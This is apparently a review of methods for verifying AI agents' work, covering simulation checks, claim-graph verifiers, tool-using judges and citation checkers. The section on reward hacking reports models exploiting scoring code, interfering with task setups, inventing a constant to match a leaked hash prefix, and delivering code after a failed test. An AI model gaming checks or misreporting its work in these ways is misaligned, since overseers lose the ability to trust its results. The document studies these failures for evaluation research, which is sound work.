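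Each of the eight cases is a gas line whose outlet pressure is too low. In one, the valve is set to 3.0 megapascals and the target is 4.0. The agent changes the valve setting and can check the result with DWSIM, a simulator of chemical processes. The prompt always stated whether the design had changed since the last simulation. Five Qwen models each attempted every case six times. In three of those attempts, the prompt also contained a rule that after a failed check and a change to the design, the next action must be a new simulation.

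| Outcome in 120 runs | With the rule | Without the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated again after the first edit | 94 | 32 |
| Edited again before simulating | 26 | 87 |
| Finished with a confirmed repair | 95 | 35 |

Telling the agent that its evidence was out of date was not enough to make it gather more. The largest model re-simulated after its first edit in 21 of 24 runs with the rule and in none without it. Even with the rule, another model did so in only 1 of 24 runs.

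In the last row, a repair counts only if the agent simulated the edited design, so an agent that picked the right pressure but didn't simulate the result would count as a failure. The 120 runs cover only eight cases, which are very similar, so they give less information than 120 separate cases would.

An instruction is a weak safeguard if some models ignore it. Zhu and colleagues stored each simulation result with a fingerprint of the design, a short code that changes when the design does. They didn't test a system that blocks the agent, but software could easily use the fingerprint to do this by refusing to issue a verdict unless the result's fingerprint matches the current design.

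They also treated convergence and the design requirement as separate checks, and a repair had to pass both. Convergence means that the solver found a solution to the model's equations, but that solution may give an outlet pressure of 3.0 megapascals when the target is 4.0. A run that stops before converging may display 4.0, but that number is only an intermediate guess.

### Factory models that run and give wrong answers

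Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, examined which errors a build-and-run check catches. They asked two Claude models to build factory simulations from short written descriptions. The simulations jump from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing its work. Their simulator, SimuLean, is unrelated to the Lean proof assistant.

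The study counted a model as valid if quantities such as throughput and machine use stayed within fixed margins of those in a reference model that the authors had written. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models, six ended at the token limit, and the other 30 produced models that ran but gave wrong answers.

The build-and-run check required a short run with no error, stall or deadlock. Every completed model passed, so the check would have rejected none of the 30 faulty ones. In a second test, 45 defects, such as wrong routes, units and capacities, were planted in correct models. The check caught four, all of them missing connections that halted a production line.

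They also wrote eight checks of how a model behaves. One uses Little's law, which relates the average number of items in a system $L$, the arrival rate $\lambda$ and the average time an item spends there $W$:

$$L=\lambda W$$

If ten parts arrive each hour and each stays for half an hour, the system should hold five parts on average. A model that averages eight over a long, steady run probably has an error in how it tracks parts.

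The eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 faulty models and 21 of the 207 valid ones, so fewer than half of the flags were right. Fifteen of the 16 faulty models they flagged had the same mistake. An agent had stopped two workstations for an operator's break but not the operator, so the simulator counted the break as work and reported the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. The checks flagged the sixteenth by coincidence. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote the checks after seeing these failures. The checks caught 11 of the 45 planted defects, while comparison with a reference model caught 32.

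Most of the errors that escaped detection were in reading the task. Two agents mistook minutes for hours and reported a throughput 60 times too low. In nine attempts, the task said demand had doubled and the starting model already included the increase, but all nine agents doubled it again. A model with this kind of error can still conserve every part and obey Little's law, because it is internally consistent even though it doesn't match the factory described. To catch the error, a verifier has to compare the model with the written description. In the demand task, the description was also ambiguous, and no agent asked what it meant.

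Building a second model separately can expose errors in the first. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop from a specification. Its three Python versions all came out about 6% slower than the published model. The authors traced the gap stage by stage and found that the published model, built by experts, reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building. After they corrected the published model and the specification, nine new agent-built models agreed with it to within 0.4%.

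Each Python version took about 14 minutes and cost about $2, so building a second model is cheap compared with building a workshop. The agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent models would give, because one language model built all nine from one specification, and an error in that specification would appear in every version. One of the study's authors wrote the specification and had helped build the original model.

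### Requirements that the simulation leaves out

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to a building and a structural simulator to check whether the result meets building-code limits for wind and earthquakes. The team also tried replacing the simulator with a language model judge, which saw the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions but no simulation results. The judge approved 49% of the designs, but the simulator found that only 21% complied, so 58% of the approved designs violated those limits. With a stronger judge, the share was nearly the same, at 57%.

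The comparison shows that reading a building's dimensions is a poor way to predict how it will behave. It doesn't show how well a judge would do if given the simulation results. The simulator's verdicts were bound to look perfect because the same calculation defined the right answer.

Designs that passed the simulator's checks during the search often failed other checks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposing the changes, 91% of the designs met the code limits used in the search. In simulations that the search had not used, 61% of the designs passed under recorded earthquake motions and 70% under changing wind. A rule that the clear span of a beam must be at least four times its depth was met by 46%, and 36% passed every check.

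Checking the beam rule takes only one division, but the search hadn't included it. The search tended to thicken columns until the building was stiff enough, which shortened the clear span between them. When Jiang and colleagues enforced the rule from the start, the share of designs that met the code limits fell from 91% to 62%, but the share that passed every check rose from 36% to 45%.

The additional earthquake and wind simulations used the same physical model as the search, so they could not reveal an error in that model.

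### Simulator fidelity

The choice of physical model can change whether a design passes. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira simulated two automated vehicles that carry parts between three machines along narrow aisles. A part spent an average of 787 seconds in the system when travel times were fixed, and 878 seconds when they were based on distance and speed. When a physics engine simulated the vehicles' movement, they got in each other's way and the average rose to 983 seconds. If the limit were 900 seconds, the design would pass with the first two models and fail with the third.

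The third figure is an average of only five runs, which ranged from 638 to 1,248 seconds, so the effect of congestion is uncertain. No real vehicles were measured.

The Sleipner A gas platform shows how a physical test can contradict a simulation. In 1991 its concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord while engineers were lowering it in a controlled test. The designers had simulated the structure by dividing it into small elements, a standard method. Investigators found that the elements were too coarse where the hollow concrete cells met, and that the simulation had underestimated the shear forces there by almost half. The steel reinforcement there was also inadequate. A more careful simulation after the accident predicted failure near the actual depth.

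Running the original simulation again would have repeated the error, but refining the elements might have revealed it before the test. Xue and colleagues did a similar check on a lowering operation by halving the simulator's time step twice. The predicted moment of contact with the seabed moved by at most 0.0055 seconds, which is below the 0.01-second tolerance they applied to generated programs. Refinement shows whether the solver is accurate enough for its equations, but not whether the equations describe a real cable at sea. Xue and colleagues state that passing their verifier doesn't validate predictions for field conditions.

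Only measurements can test that. Suppose an engineer hangs loads of 500 and then 1,000 newtons from the steel bar and measures sags of 1.6 and 3.2 mm, as the formula predicts. These results support the stiffness figure and the assumption that the wall holds the bar rigidly, and they make the prediction of 6.4 mm at 2,000 newtons more credible. At 10,000 newtons, the formula predicts that the bar will sag 32 mm and spring back when the load is removed. A bar of ordinary structural steel would stay bent. The tests with small loads could not reveal this, because the formula is accurate for small loads and does not account for permanent bending.

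Disagreement is often more informative than agreement, provided the measurement is sound, because it shows that something in the model or its settings is wrong. Agreement can mean very little. If the engineer had chosen the stiffness figure to fit the two measured sags, the model would match them even if the wall gave way slightly and the steel was stiffer than that figure. A longer bar in the same wall would be a better test, because the two errors would no longer cancel. This is a small example of the problem Oreskes and colleagues described, that a false model can still predict well.

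Vyas and Stoev compared the PHACT checkers with published values in two of the five fields. The checkers matched DNA melting temperatures to within 1 °C and the chirp mass of an observed black-hole merger to within one solar mass. Vyas and Stoev treat this as evidence that they implemented the equations correctly. They also point out that their equations for drug particles leave out forces from water bound to the particles' surfaces, so a formulation that the checker certifies as stable may still clump in the laboratory.

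## Building a verdict from recorded checks

PHACT can check a design only after someone has turned the goal into equations, but most tasks for AI agents are given as a few sentences of English. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for such tasks. Language models choose and run the checks, which can be tests, file inspections, symbolic calculations or proofs. Ordinary code then computes the verdict from the recorded results. The output is a certificate that lists each requirement with the evidence for it, so a reader who doubts the verdict can repeat a particular check.

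Six model roles share the work. Each starts with no memory of the others' conversations and receives only what the code passes to it. A role can propose a claim, requirement or check, or review a result, but no role can award a pass.

### Requirements written without the agent's account

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy `customers.csv` to `clean.csv` without the repeated rows, keeping the other rows in order and leaving the original file unchanged. The agent reports that it removed 12 of the 100 rows as repeats and that its own test passed.

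The first role, the extractor, breaks this report into claims and notes which claims rely on others. Claim A might be that `customers.csv` contains 12 repeated rows, and claim B, which relies on A, that `clean.csv` has 88 rows. The final claim, F, is that the files are as the user wanted. The code also adds a claim for every tool call in the run record, with a fingerprint of the recorded result, so that claims about what happened don't depend on the agent's summary. The extractor finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence which claims it lists.

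The second role, the compiler, lists the conditions that each claim must meet. For F, it receives only the task and a description of the files before the run. It doesn't see the agent's report, the run record or the finished files. In the example it should arrive at three conditions:

- Content: `clean.csv` contains each distinct row exactly once.
- Order: the rows keep their original order.
- Preservation: `customers.csv` is the same as before.

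If the compiler had read the agent's report, it might have required only that `clean.csv` have 88 rows and that the test pass, which a file of 88 wrong rows could satisfy.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe building a verifier for agents that use web browsers. When one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done, so they now write the criteria from the task alone. They informally estimate that this and other changes to the criteria account for about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people. They also found that models often invent requirements the user never stated, and agents then lose marks for not meeting them.

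Agent-as-a-Verifier has a third role, the critic, to catch both kinds of mistake. The critic looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false, or one in which the claim is true but a condition fails. If the compiler had left out the order condition, the critic could describe a `clean.csv` with the right rows in alphabetical order. If the compiler had required exactly 88 rows, the critic could suppose that the agent had miscounted and the correct file has 89. The compiler then repairs its list of conditions. If an objection remains after the last round (the fourth, in the selection experiment), the claim stays unverified.

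The critic runs no code, so it can only find the gaps it thinks of. The compiler's independence is also limited, because it may choose the same wrong reading as the agent when a phrase is ambiguous. For example, "repeated rows" could mean identical rows or rows with the same customer number. In the experiments, only the prompts limited which tools each role could use, though a sandbox cut off network access for the roles that gather evidence.

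### From results to a verdict

The fourth role, the oracle, proposes a way to check each condition. The executor runs the check and saves the evidence. The judger then reviews whether the check tests the condition and whether the executor ran it as proposed, and it can order up to three repeats.

Every check has one of four results: the condition holds, the check refutes it, the check is unavailable because the captured environment can't support it, or the check itself fails, for example because a program crashes. The code also records where the evidence came from. If a condition concerns the delivered files, evidence from the run record alone can neither confirm nor refute it.

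Evidence can be conclusive or limited. A program that compares every row of the two files gives conclusive evidence for the content condition. Reading the agent's script and reasoning that it keeps the rows in order gives limited evidence, and the certificate must list the assumptions behind that reasoning. Limited evidence can support a condition but cannot refute one.

The table shows how the rules turn these results into a verdict on F.

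| Results for the three conditions | Verdict on F |
| --- | --- |
| All hold on conclusive evidence | VERIFIED |
| All hold, but the evidence for one is limited | SUPPORTED |
| Content and order hold, but no copy of the original file exists to compare | PARTIAL |
| Content and preservation hold, but the program that checks order crashes | UNVERIFIED |
| A conclusive check finds a row missing | REFUTED |

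A conclusive refutation of a required condition decides the verdict even if other checks crash. The compiler can also mark a condition as advisory, in which case a violation counts as an unavailable check. If all the evidence for F comes from the run record, the verdict is UNVERIFIED.

A claim in the middle of the graph can be no stronger than the claims it relies on. If $v_{\text{own}}(c)$ is the verdict from the checks on claim $c$ itself, and the claims $c'$ are those it relies on, then

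$$v(c)=\min\Bigl(v_{\text{own}}(c),\ \min_{c'\to c}v(c')\Bigr)$$

with the order REFUTED, UNVERIFIED, PARTIAL, VERIFIED from lowest to highest. If the check on claim A crashes, A is UNVERIFIED and so is claim B, even if a count confirms that `clean.csv` has 88 rows. If the check finds 11 repeated rows instead of 12, both are REFUTED. The rule doesn't apply to F, whose verdict depends only on the three conditions. An agent can miscount the repeated rows and still deliver a correct file.

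PARTIAL and UNVERIFIED let the verifier abstain. Sauron, Sanayei and colleagues' verifier, also keeps the evidence behind each verdict, but it has only two verdicts. If its budget runs out, it marks the criterion as unmet. The verdict alone therefore doesn't show whether a file is missing or Sauron ran out of budget before finding it. That may be acceptable when every uncertain case should fail, but it is a drawback when someone wants to know what to check next.

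Under Sun and colleagues' definition of PARTIAL, a candidate qualifies even if every check was unavailable and nothing was confirmed. In their order of verdicts, that candidate would rank above one that met two conditions before the third check crashed. The fixed rules make a verdict reproducible from the same evidence, but they don't make the ranking sensible in every case, and they can't detect a missing condition or a careless review.

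### Choosing among finished runs

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) report in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that this release revised 28 tasks after community review. For each task, the candidates were five recorded runs that the benchmark's tests had already graded. Sun and colleagues repeated each run's commands in the official environment to recreate its final state, then had the verifier rank the five candidates.

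All five runs pass on 50 tasks and none passes on three, so choosing between runs matters only on the other 36. The main comparison is with *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which compares recorded runs in pairs and picks the run with the highest score.

| Verifier | Successes on 36 tasks | Successes on 89 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published setting, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
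| Agent-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Perfect selection | 36 | 86 |

The paper claims a lead of six tasks over the strongest baseline, but that baseline is the strongest only among those using the same model. The lead over the best published setting is about two tasks.

The counting rule may account for some of that lead. A task counts as a success if any of the top-ranked candidates passes, even when several tie for first place. If three candidates are VERIFIED and only two pass the benchmark, the task counts as a success, but a developer who submitted one of the three at random would fail a third of the time. A verifier that ranked all five candidates equally on every task would score 36 out of 36.

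Ties are likely under these rules because two VERIFIED candidates always tie, since neither can have a violated or unconfirmed condition. The scoring baseline produces finer scores, so exact ties should be less common there. Sun and colleagues don't report how many tasks had ties or how many successes would remain if the system had to pick one candidate. The figure of 30 is therefore an upper limit on the system's expected successes when it breaks ties at random.

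The paper also gives three different rules for ranking candidates with equal verdicts. In the main formula, the candidate with fewer violated advisory conditions ranks higher. In an appendix, the candidate with the larger share of confirmed conditions for the final claim ranks higher, while the discussion of the errors refers to the share for the whole claim graph. Anyone trying to reproduce the result would have to choose one.

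Sun and colleagues attribute their system's lead to the baseline's closely spaced scores. They report that 77% of these lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decide the ranking. But closely spaced scores can still be in the right order, so a better test of this explanation would be to repeat the scoring and see whether the order changes. Another explanation is that Agent-as-a-Verifier can inspect the final state, while the baseline only reads the run record. The experiment doesn't include a simpler verifier with the same access, or versions of the system without the critic or the judger. According to the main formula, only F counts, so the claim graph can't have contributed to the ranking.

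The checking takes tens of minutes per run, while the scoring baseline needs about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds.

### The six misses

In two of the six misses, the verifier passed a failing candidate because it compared the agent's work with something the agent had produced. In one example of this error, the task was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier used the agent's repaired database as the standard for correct contents, so the check was bound to succeed. Hiding the agent's work from the compiler doesn't prevent this error, because the oracle and executor choose the evidence later.

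In two other cases, the verifier refuted the only passing candidate by reading the task too literally. One video-processing task named three Python libraries that the program could use. The verifier rejected a correct program because it also imported `sys`, which is part of Python itself. The critic should have objected that this condition was too strict.

In the last two cases, the verifier couldn't run the checks that mattered. One task was to outline cells in an image, and checking the outlines required an image model that the sandbox couldn't run. All five candidates were UNVERIFIED, and the secondary ranking put a failing one first.

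Sun and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on some tasks where Luna had made mistakes. One task asked for the document that ranks fifth by similarity to a query. A failing candidate had ranked the documents incorrectly. Luna treated the candidate's recorded ranking as proof and returned VERIFIED, whereas Terra returned PARTIAL.

The paper presents this as a false acceptance that became an abstention, but the improvement is partly luck. Terra's conditions required only that the record list a certain line as fifth and that the delivered file contain that line, not that the ranking be correct. Terra abstained because one entry was missing from the converted record. With a complete record, all its conditions would have held and the wrong document would have passed.

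Terra did better on a passing candidate for the same task. The output showing a library's version number was missing from the record, and Luna treated its absence as a refutation. Terra's judger pointed out that the record showed the library in use, and sent the check back for revision. But Terra repeated Luna's mistakes on the database and the `sys` import. Sun and colleagues chose tasks on which Luna had failed, so the trial can't show how often Terra would make new mistakes on other tasks.

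### Checking while the agent works

The same verifier can give an agent feedback while it works. The agent submits claims, and the verifier checks them in the background and returns any counterexample it finds. On two of the three benchmarks in the table, an agent that tries to stop without a certificate has to continue, up to three times for each final claim. FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems. In CyberGym, the agent must find an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version.

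| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with the verifier | Only with | Only without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, public sample | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Each version ran once per task, so some of the differences must be due to chance. Across the three benchmarks, the verifier's version solved 30 tasks that the plain version failed, and failed nine that the plain version solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments. The three extra FrontierMath problems are weak evidence by themselves, since a split of three to zero would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

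One FrontierMath problem shows how the feedback can help. Both versions of the agent first reached the same wrong value, which differed from the correct one by about $e^{-34.6}$, or roughly $10^{-15}$. A numerical check at ordinary precision can't reliably detect a difference that small. The verifier refuted the value analytically, and the agent corrected it.

The gains don't show that this form of verification is a good use of computation. It made the work take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues didn't give the plain agent the same amount of computation. A plain agent that had to review its work three times before stopping might also have solved more tasks. The CyberGym comparison is the fairest in this respect because both versions had a two-hour limit per task and neither was forced to continue, though the verifier's model calls still added computation. The verifier also used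 the same model as the agent, so both could misread something in the same way.

### A wrong eigenvector with full marks

In one Terminal-Bench task, the verifier refuted a program that had earned full marks. An eigenvector of a matrix $A$ is a non-zero vector $v$ that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that $Av=\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue (both may be complex). The task asks for a function that finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, and its eigenvector, for any real matrix with up to ten rows and columns. The function must be faster than a reference version in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and its result must satisfy this test:

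```python
np.allclose(A @ eigenvec, eigenval * eigenvec)
```

According to NumPy's documentation, this compares the two vectors entry by entry, and by default accepts entries $x$ and $y$ if

$$|x-y|\le 10^{-8}+10^{-5}|y|$$

To save time, the candidate used a formula for $2\times 2$ matrices. With $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second, it solved a quadratic equation for the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Whenever $b$ wasn't zero, it then returned a scaled version of the vector $(b, \lambda-a)$. This is correct in exact arithmetic. For example, the first row of the eigenvector equation requires $ab+b(\lambda-a)=\lambda b$, which always holds.

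The executor tested 4,083 matrices and found one on which the formula fails. Rounded, it is

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}-5.4\times10^{23}&-5.4\times10^{23}\\-0.53&0.93\end{bmatrix}$$

The exact eigenvalue differs from $a$ by only about half a unit. The computer stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits, and $a$ has 24 digits before the decimal point. Near $a$, neighbouring numbers that the computer can represent are about 67 million apart, so the computed eigenvalue $\hat\lambda$ is exactly equal to $a$. The difference $\hat\lambda-a$ is then zero, and after scaling, the eigenvector $\hat v$ has the entries −1 and 0. The two sides of the test are

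$$A\hat v=\begin{bmatrix}5.44\times10^{23}\\0.53\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat\lambda\hat v=\begin{bmatrix}5.44\times10^{23}\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

In the second row, $x=0.53$ and $y=0$, so the test allows a difference of only $10^{-8}$ and fails.

The second entry of the eigenvector should have been about $-9.66\times10^{-25}$. Despite its size, this entry matters because multiplying it by the eigenvalue gives the missing 0.53. Another formula, with entries $\lambda-d$ and $c$, avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers and passes the test on this matrix. NumPy's own routine also passes, so the requirement was achievable.

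The benchmark missed the error because it checked very few matrices, all with entries of ordinary size. Its two correctness tests both reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so together they check only one matrix for each size from two to ten. The speed test generates another 100 matrices per size but never checks the answers. Checking them would probably not have exposed the error either, because the matrices' entries come from the same distribution and rarely differ enormously in size.

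The selection experiment counts this candidate as correct because its labels come from the benchmark's tests. A verifier that refutes the candidate and ranks a failing run first would lose credit, even though the error it found is real.

### Reward hacking or an undetected bug

Sun and colleagues call this candidate a case of reward hacking. Their abstract refers to several such solutions, but they describe only the eigenvector program in detail. Roth and colleagues define reward hacking broadly, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A function that returns a wrong eigenvector for some valid inputs arguably does that, but under this definition almost any bug that the tests miss could count as reward hacking.

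Other definitions also depend on how the agent got its reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in scoring code or interfered with the task's setup instead of solving the problem, and showed awareness that users didn't want this. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes violations from unearned passes, in which an agent gets credit for work that doesn't meet the task's requirements. Calling a pass a violation requires evidence of a concrete way around the evaluation or a deliberate misrepresentation, of intent to use it, and of a connection to the grade.

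In one of their violations, from the same benchmark, the agent had learned the first six characters of the correct answer, which was a hash, a long code computed from other data. It invented a constant that had no justification except that it made the agent's own calculation produce a hash starting with those six characters. In one of their unearned passes without a violation, an agent wrote all the required tests but put them in the wrong file, and the benchmark's checks didn't detect the error.

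The eigenvector program is closer to the misplaced tests. Its shortcut formula is a reasonable response to the demand for speed, and the formula's fault is common in numerical programming. Sun and colleagues report no sign that the agent had read the benchmark's tests or written its program around them. The agent's own first tests, on 500 matrices per size, used entries of ordinary magnitude and found no errors.

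In a later test with entries of very different sizes, the `np.allclose` check failed for a 2×2 matrix, but the agent delivered the faulty formula anyway. This suggests carelessness, and if the agent had then told the user that all its tests passed, the report would have been misleading. It doesn't show that the agent expected the benchmark to miss the fault, so "undetected bug" fits the published evidence better.

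The label affects what needs fixing. If an agent finds answers that the benchmark left accessible, the maintainers need to block access to them, and the developer may need to change how it trains the agent. For the eigenvector task, it would help to add matrices with entries of very different sizes and to check the results of the speed test. A developer who trains on the benchmark's rewards still has some reason to worry about undetected bugs, since training would reinforce the faulty formula whether or not the agent meant to exploit the tests.

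## When the extra checking is worth its cost

An agentic check usually takes more time and computation than a one-shot check. AgentV-RL's check used about three times as many tokens, and Sun and colleagues' verifier made an agent take about ten times as long to do its work. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how many errors it prevents, how serious those errors would be, and how well a one-shot check would do with the same time and computation.

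### Agentic judges on fixed pairs of responses

In many benchmarks for judges, the judge has to pick the better response in each of a set of fixed pairs. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three that only reason in text, taking some scores from the original papers and running the released code to get the rest.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
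| TIR-Judge, 8B | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model, 8B | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification, 8B | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent, 8B | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis, 7B | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM, 7B | Reading | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM, 7B | Reading | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Reading | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

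TIR-Judge scores highest on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but two of the reading judges score slightly higher than it on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges score below all three reading judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

The scores by subject don't suggest that TIR-Judge's lead comes mainly from Python. On RM-Bench it beats the best reading judge by 10.8 points in chat, although its training rewarded it for not running code on questions of general helpfulness. On JudgeBench's mathematics questions, where Python ought to be useful, it scores 71.8, below RRM's 83.2.

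These judges differ in more than their access to tools. They have different base models, and the three reading judges were trained to compare responses, while VerifiAgent ran on Qwen3-8B without such training. VerifiAgent was also designed to check one answer, not to choose between two. The table lists accuracy but not computation, so it can't show which judge is best for a given compute budget.

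You et al. point out that fixed pairs of responses only partly test how well a judge seeks evidence, because the responses usually contain everything the judge needs. A judge that checks an agent's work, however, may need to look at a file or a database. This is a reasonable defence of judges that inspect an agent's environment, but it is less convincing for mathematics and code, where running a program can provide evidence even when the text is complete.

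### Adding search and code execution to a judge

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) adds tools to existing judges, which makes for a closer comparison. The tools are a fact checker that searches the web, a code interpreter, and a version of the interpreter with instructions for checking mathematics. A model first decides which tools suit each response, the system runs them, and a model then reads the results and picks the better response. If no tool seems useful, the original judge decides.

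For long factual answers, the benefit of tools depended heavily on the judge's original prompt. Findeis and colleagues took pairs of similar answers and inserted one to three factual errors into one answer in each pair. With a short prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 63% of pairs without tools and 81% with them. With a longer prompt that asked it to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. A developer who tested only the short prompt would attribute an 18-point gain to the tools, although better instructions could have provided most of it.

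The clearest gain was on difficult programming problems. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct program in 38% of pairs, worse than guessing. Adding tools raised this to 72%. GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs, while the correct ones came from the dataset, so the judges may have preferred the style of model-written code. On simple programming problems, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o judges already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code execution system introduced noise.

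The results for mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools were right about 56% of the time, less often than the longer prompt without tools. On another set of 483 problems, adding tools to the longer prompt raised its score from 87.9% to 92.6%.

Giving GPT-4o access to search and code, without the steps for choosing and using them, brought no notable gain on any of the four datasets. It also led to some verdicts that the software could not read. These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer models may need less guidance. The agentic steps took most of the experiments' computation, and the one-shot judges were not given a comparable amount to repeat their judgements.

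### Citation lookups that flag real papers

An agentic check can also be more expensive and make more of one kind of error. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and language models that look for faulty citations, which are either invented or give wrong details of a real paper. The table shows results on 1,119 entries. False acceptance means passing a faulty citation, and false rejection means flagging a correct one.

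| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, one call | 16.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1, up to five database lookups | 3.3% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based program alone | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain entries | 1.0% | 3.7% |

With lookups, GPT-5.1 missed far fewer faulty citations but flagged more correct ones. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, even though each database covers only part of the literature. Sonnet 4.6, which was more careful without tools, rejected correct citations about 3.4 times as often when it could call the rule-based program.

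Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of faulty citations in conference papers. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 citations would be faulty. With lookups, GPT-5.1 would catch two or three more of those 20 than without them, but it would also flag about 66 more correct citations, and a person would have to check each flag. The agentic version increased the reviewers' work even though it had more resources than the one-shot model, which made only one call per entry.

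The problem is how the model used the lookups. It could instead flag an entry only when several databases have no record of it, or when a record contradicts it. The same team developed the program in the last two rows alongside the benchmark, so they treat those results as an upper limit on how well such a system would do elsewhere.

### Finer and repeated one-shot judgements

A developer can also use extra computation to improve one-shot judgements. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which Sun and colleagues used as a baseline, does this in three ways, without tools.

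It first replaces the judge's single score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes one. This helps separate runs that would otherwise tie, which happens often when a judge scores on a scale of 1 to 5. Suppose the model assigns run A an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, and run B a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge scores both runs 5, while the averages are 4.8 and 4.6.

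The method also repeats the judgement and asks about separate criteria: whether the run meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors. Let $q_{ck}(s)$ be the probability that the model gives to score $s$ when it judges a run $\tau$ by criterion $c$ for the $k$th time. With $C$ criteria and $K$ repeats, the reward for the run is the average expected score:

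$$R=\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\sum_{s}s\,q_{ck}(s)$$

One test measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful Terminal-Bench run above a failed one. Increasing the number of score levels to 20 raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%, and repeating the scoring 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Judging on a single criterion gave 75.2% to 76.4%, depending on the criterion, and combining all three gave 78.3%. Finer scores need the least extra computation because they use probabilities the model has already computed. Each additional repeat helps less because averaging removes random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

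To compare two runs, the method scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and converts their difference into a probability that the first run is better:

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

Since the difference can't exceed 1, this probability always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and a difference of 0.2 gives only 0.55. This may partly explain the closely spaced scores that Sun and colleagues criticised. A value near 0.5 under this formula doesn't mean the judge was close to guessing.

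The table shows how much the method helped when it chose among several runs of the same task.

| Success rate (%) | One run | Chosen run | At least one run succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, five runs by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one run by each of three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

The method achieved about 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench, or three more tasks out of 89, and about 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Its SWE-bench Verified score was 1.4 points above the 76.8% from always using Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models. In an earlier post about the method, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% on Terminal-Bench with runs by Claude Opus 4.6, so the gain also depends on which model produces the candidates.

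### What a run record leaves unsettled

One Terminal-Bench task shows a limit of judging without tools. The agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster but returned the same results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it created a new database and never compared the queries on the real one. Gemini's assessment mentioned this difference but called it minor.

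Over 100 repeats, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale gave the two runs equal scores 88 times and preferred the right one 12 times. Averaging over the same five scores removed the ties, and the judge then preferred the right run 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. The finer scores helped, since breaking the ties at random would have given the right run about 56 wins. But an agentic verifier could run both queries on the real database and compare the results, which would be much stronger evidence than any score based on the record.

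The judge's scores also tended to rise during a run, even when the run failed. The rank correlation between a step's position and the score at that step averaged 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones, so some of the score seems to reflect the appearance of progress.

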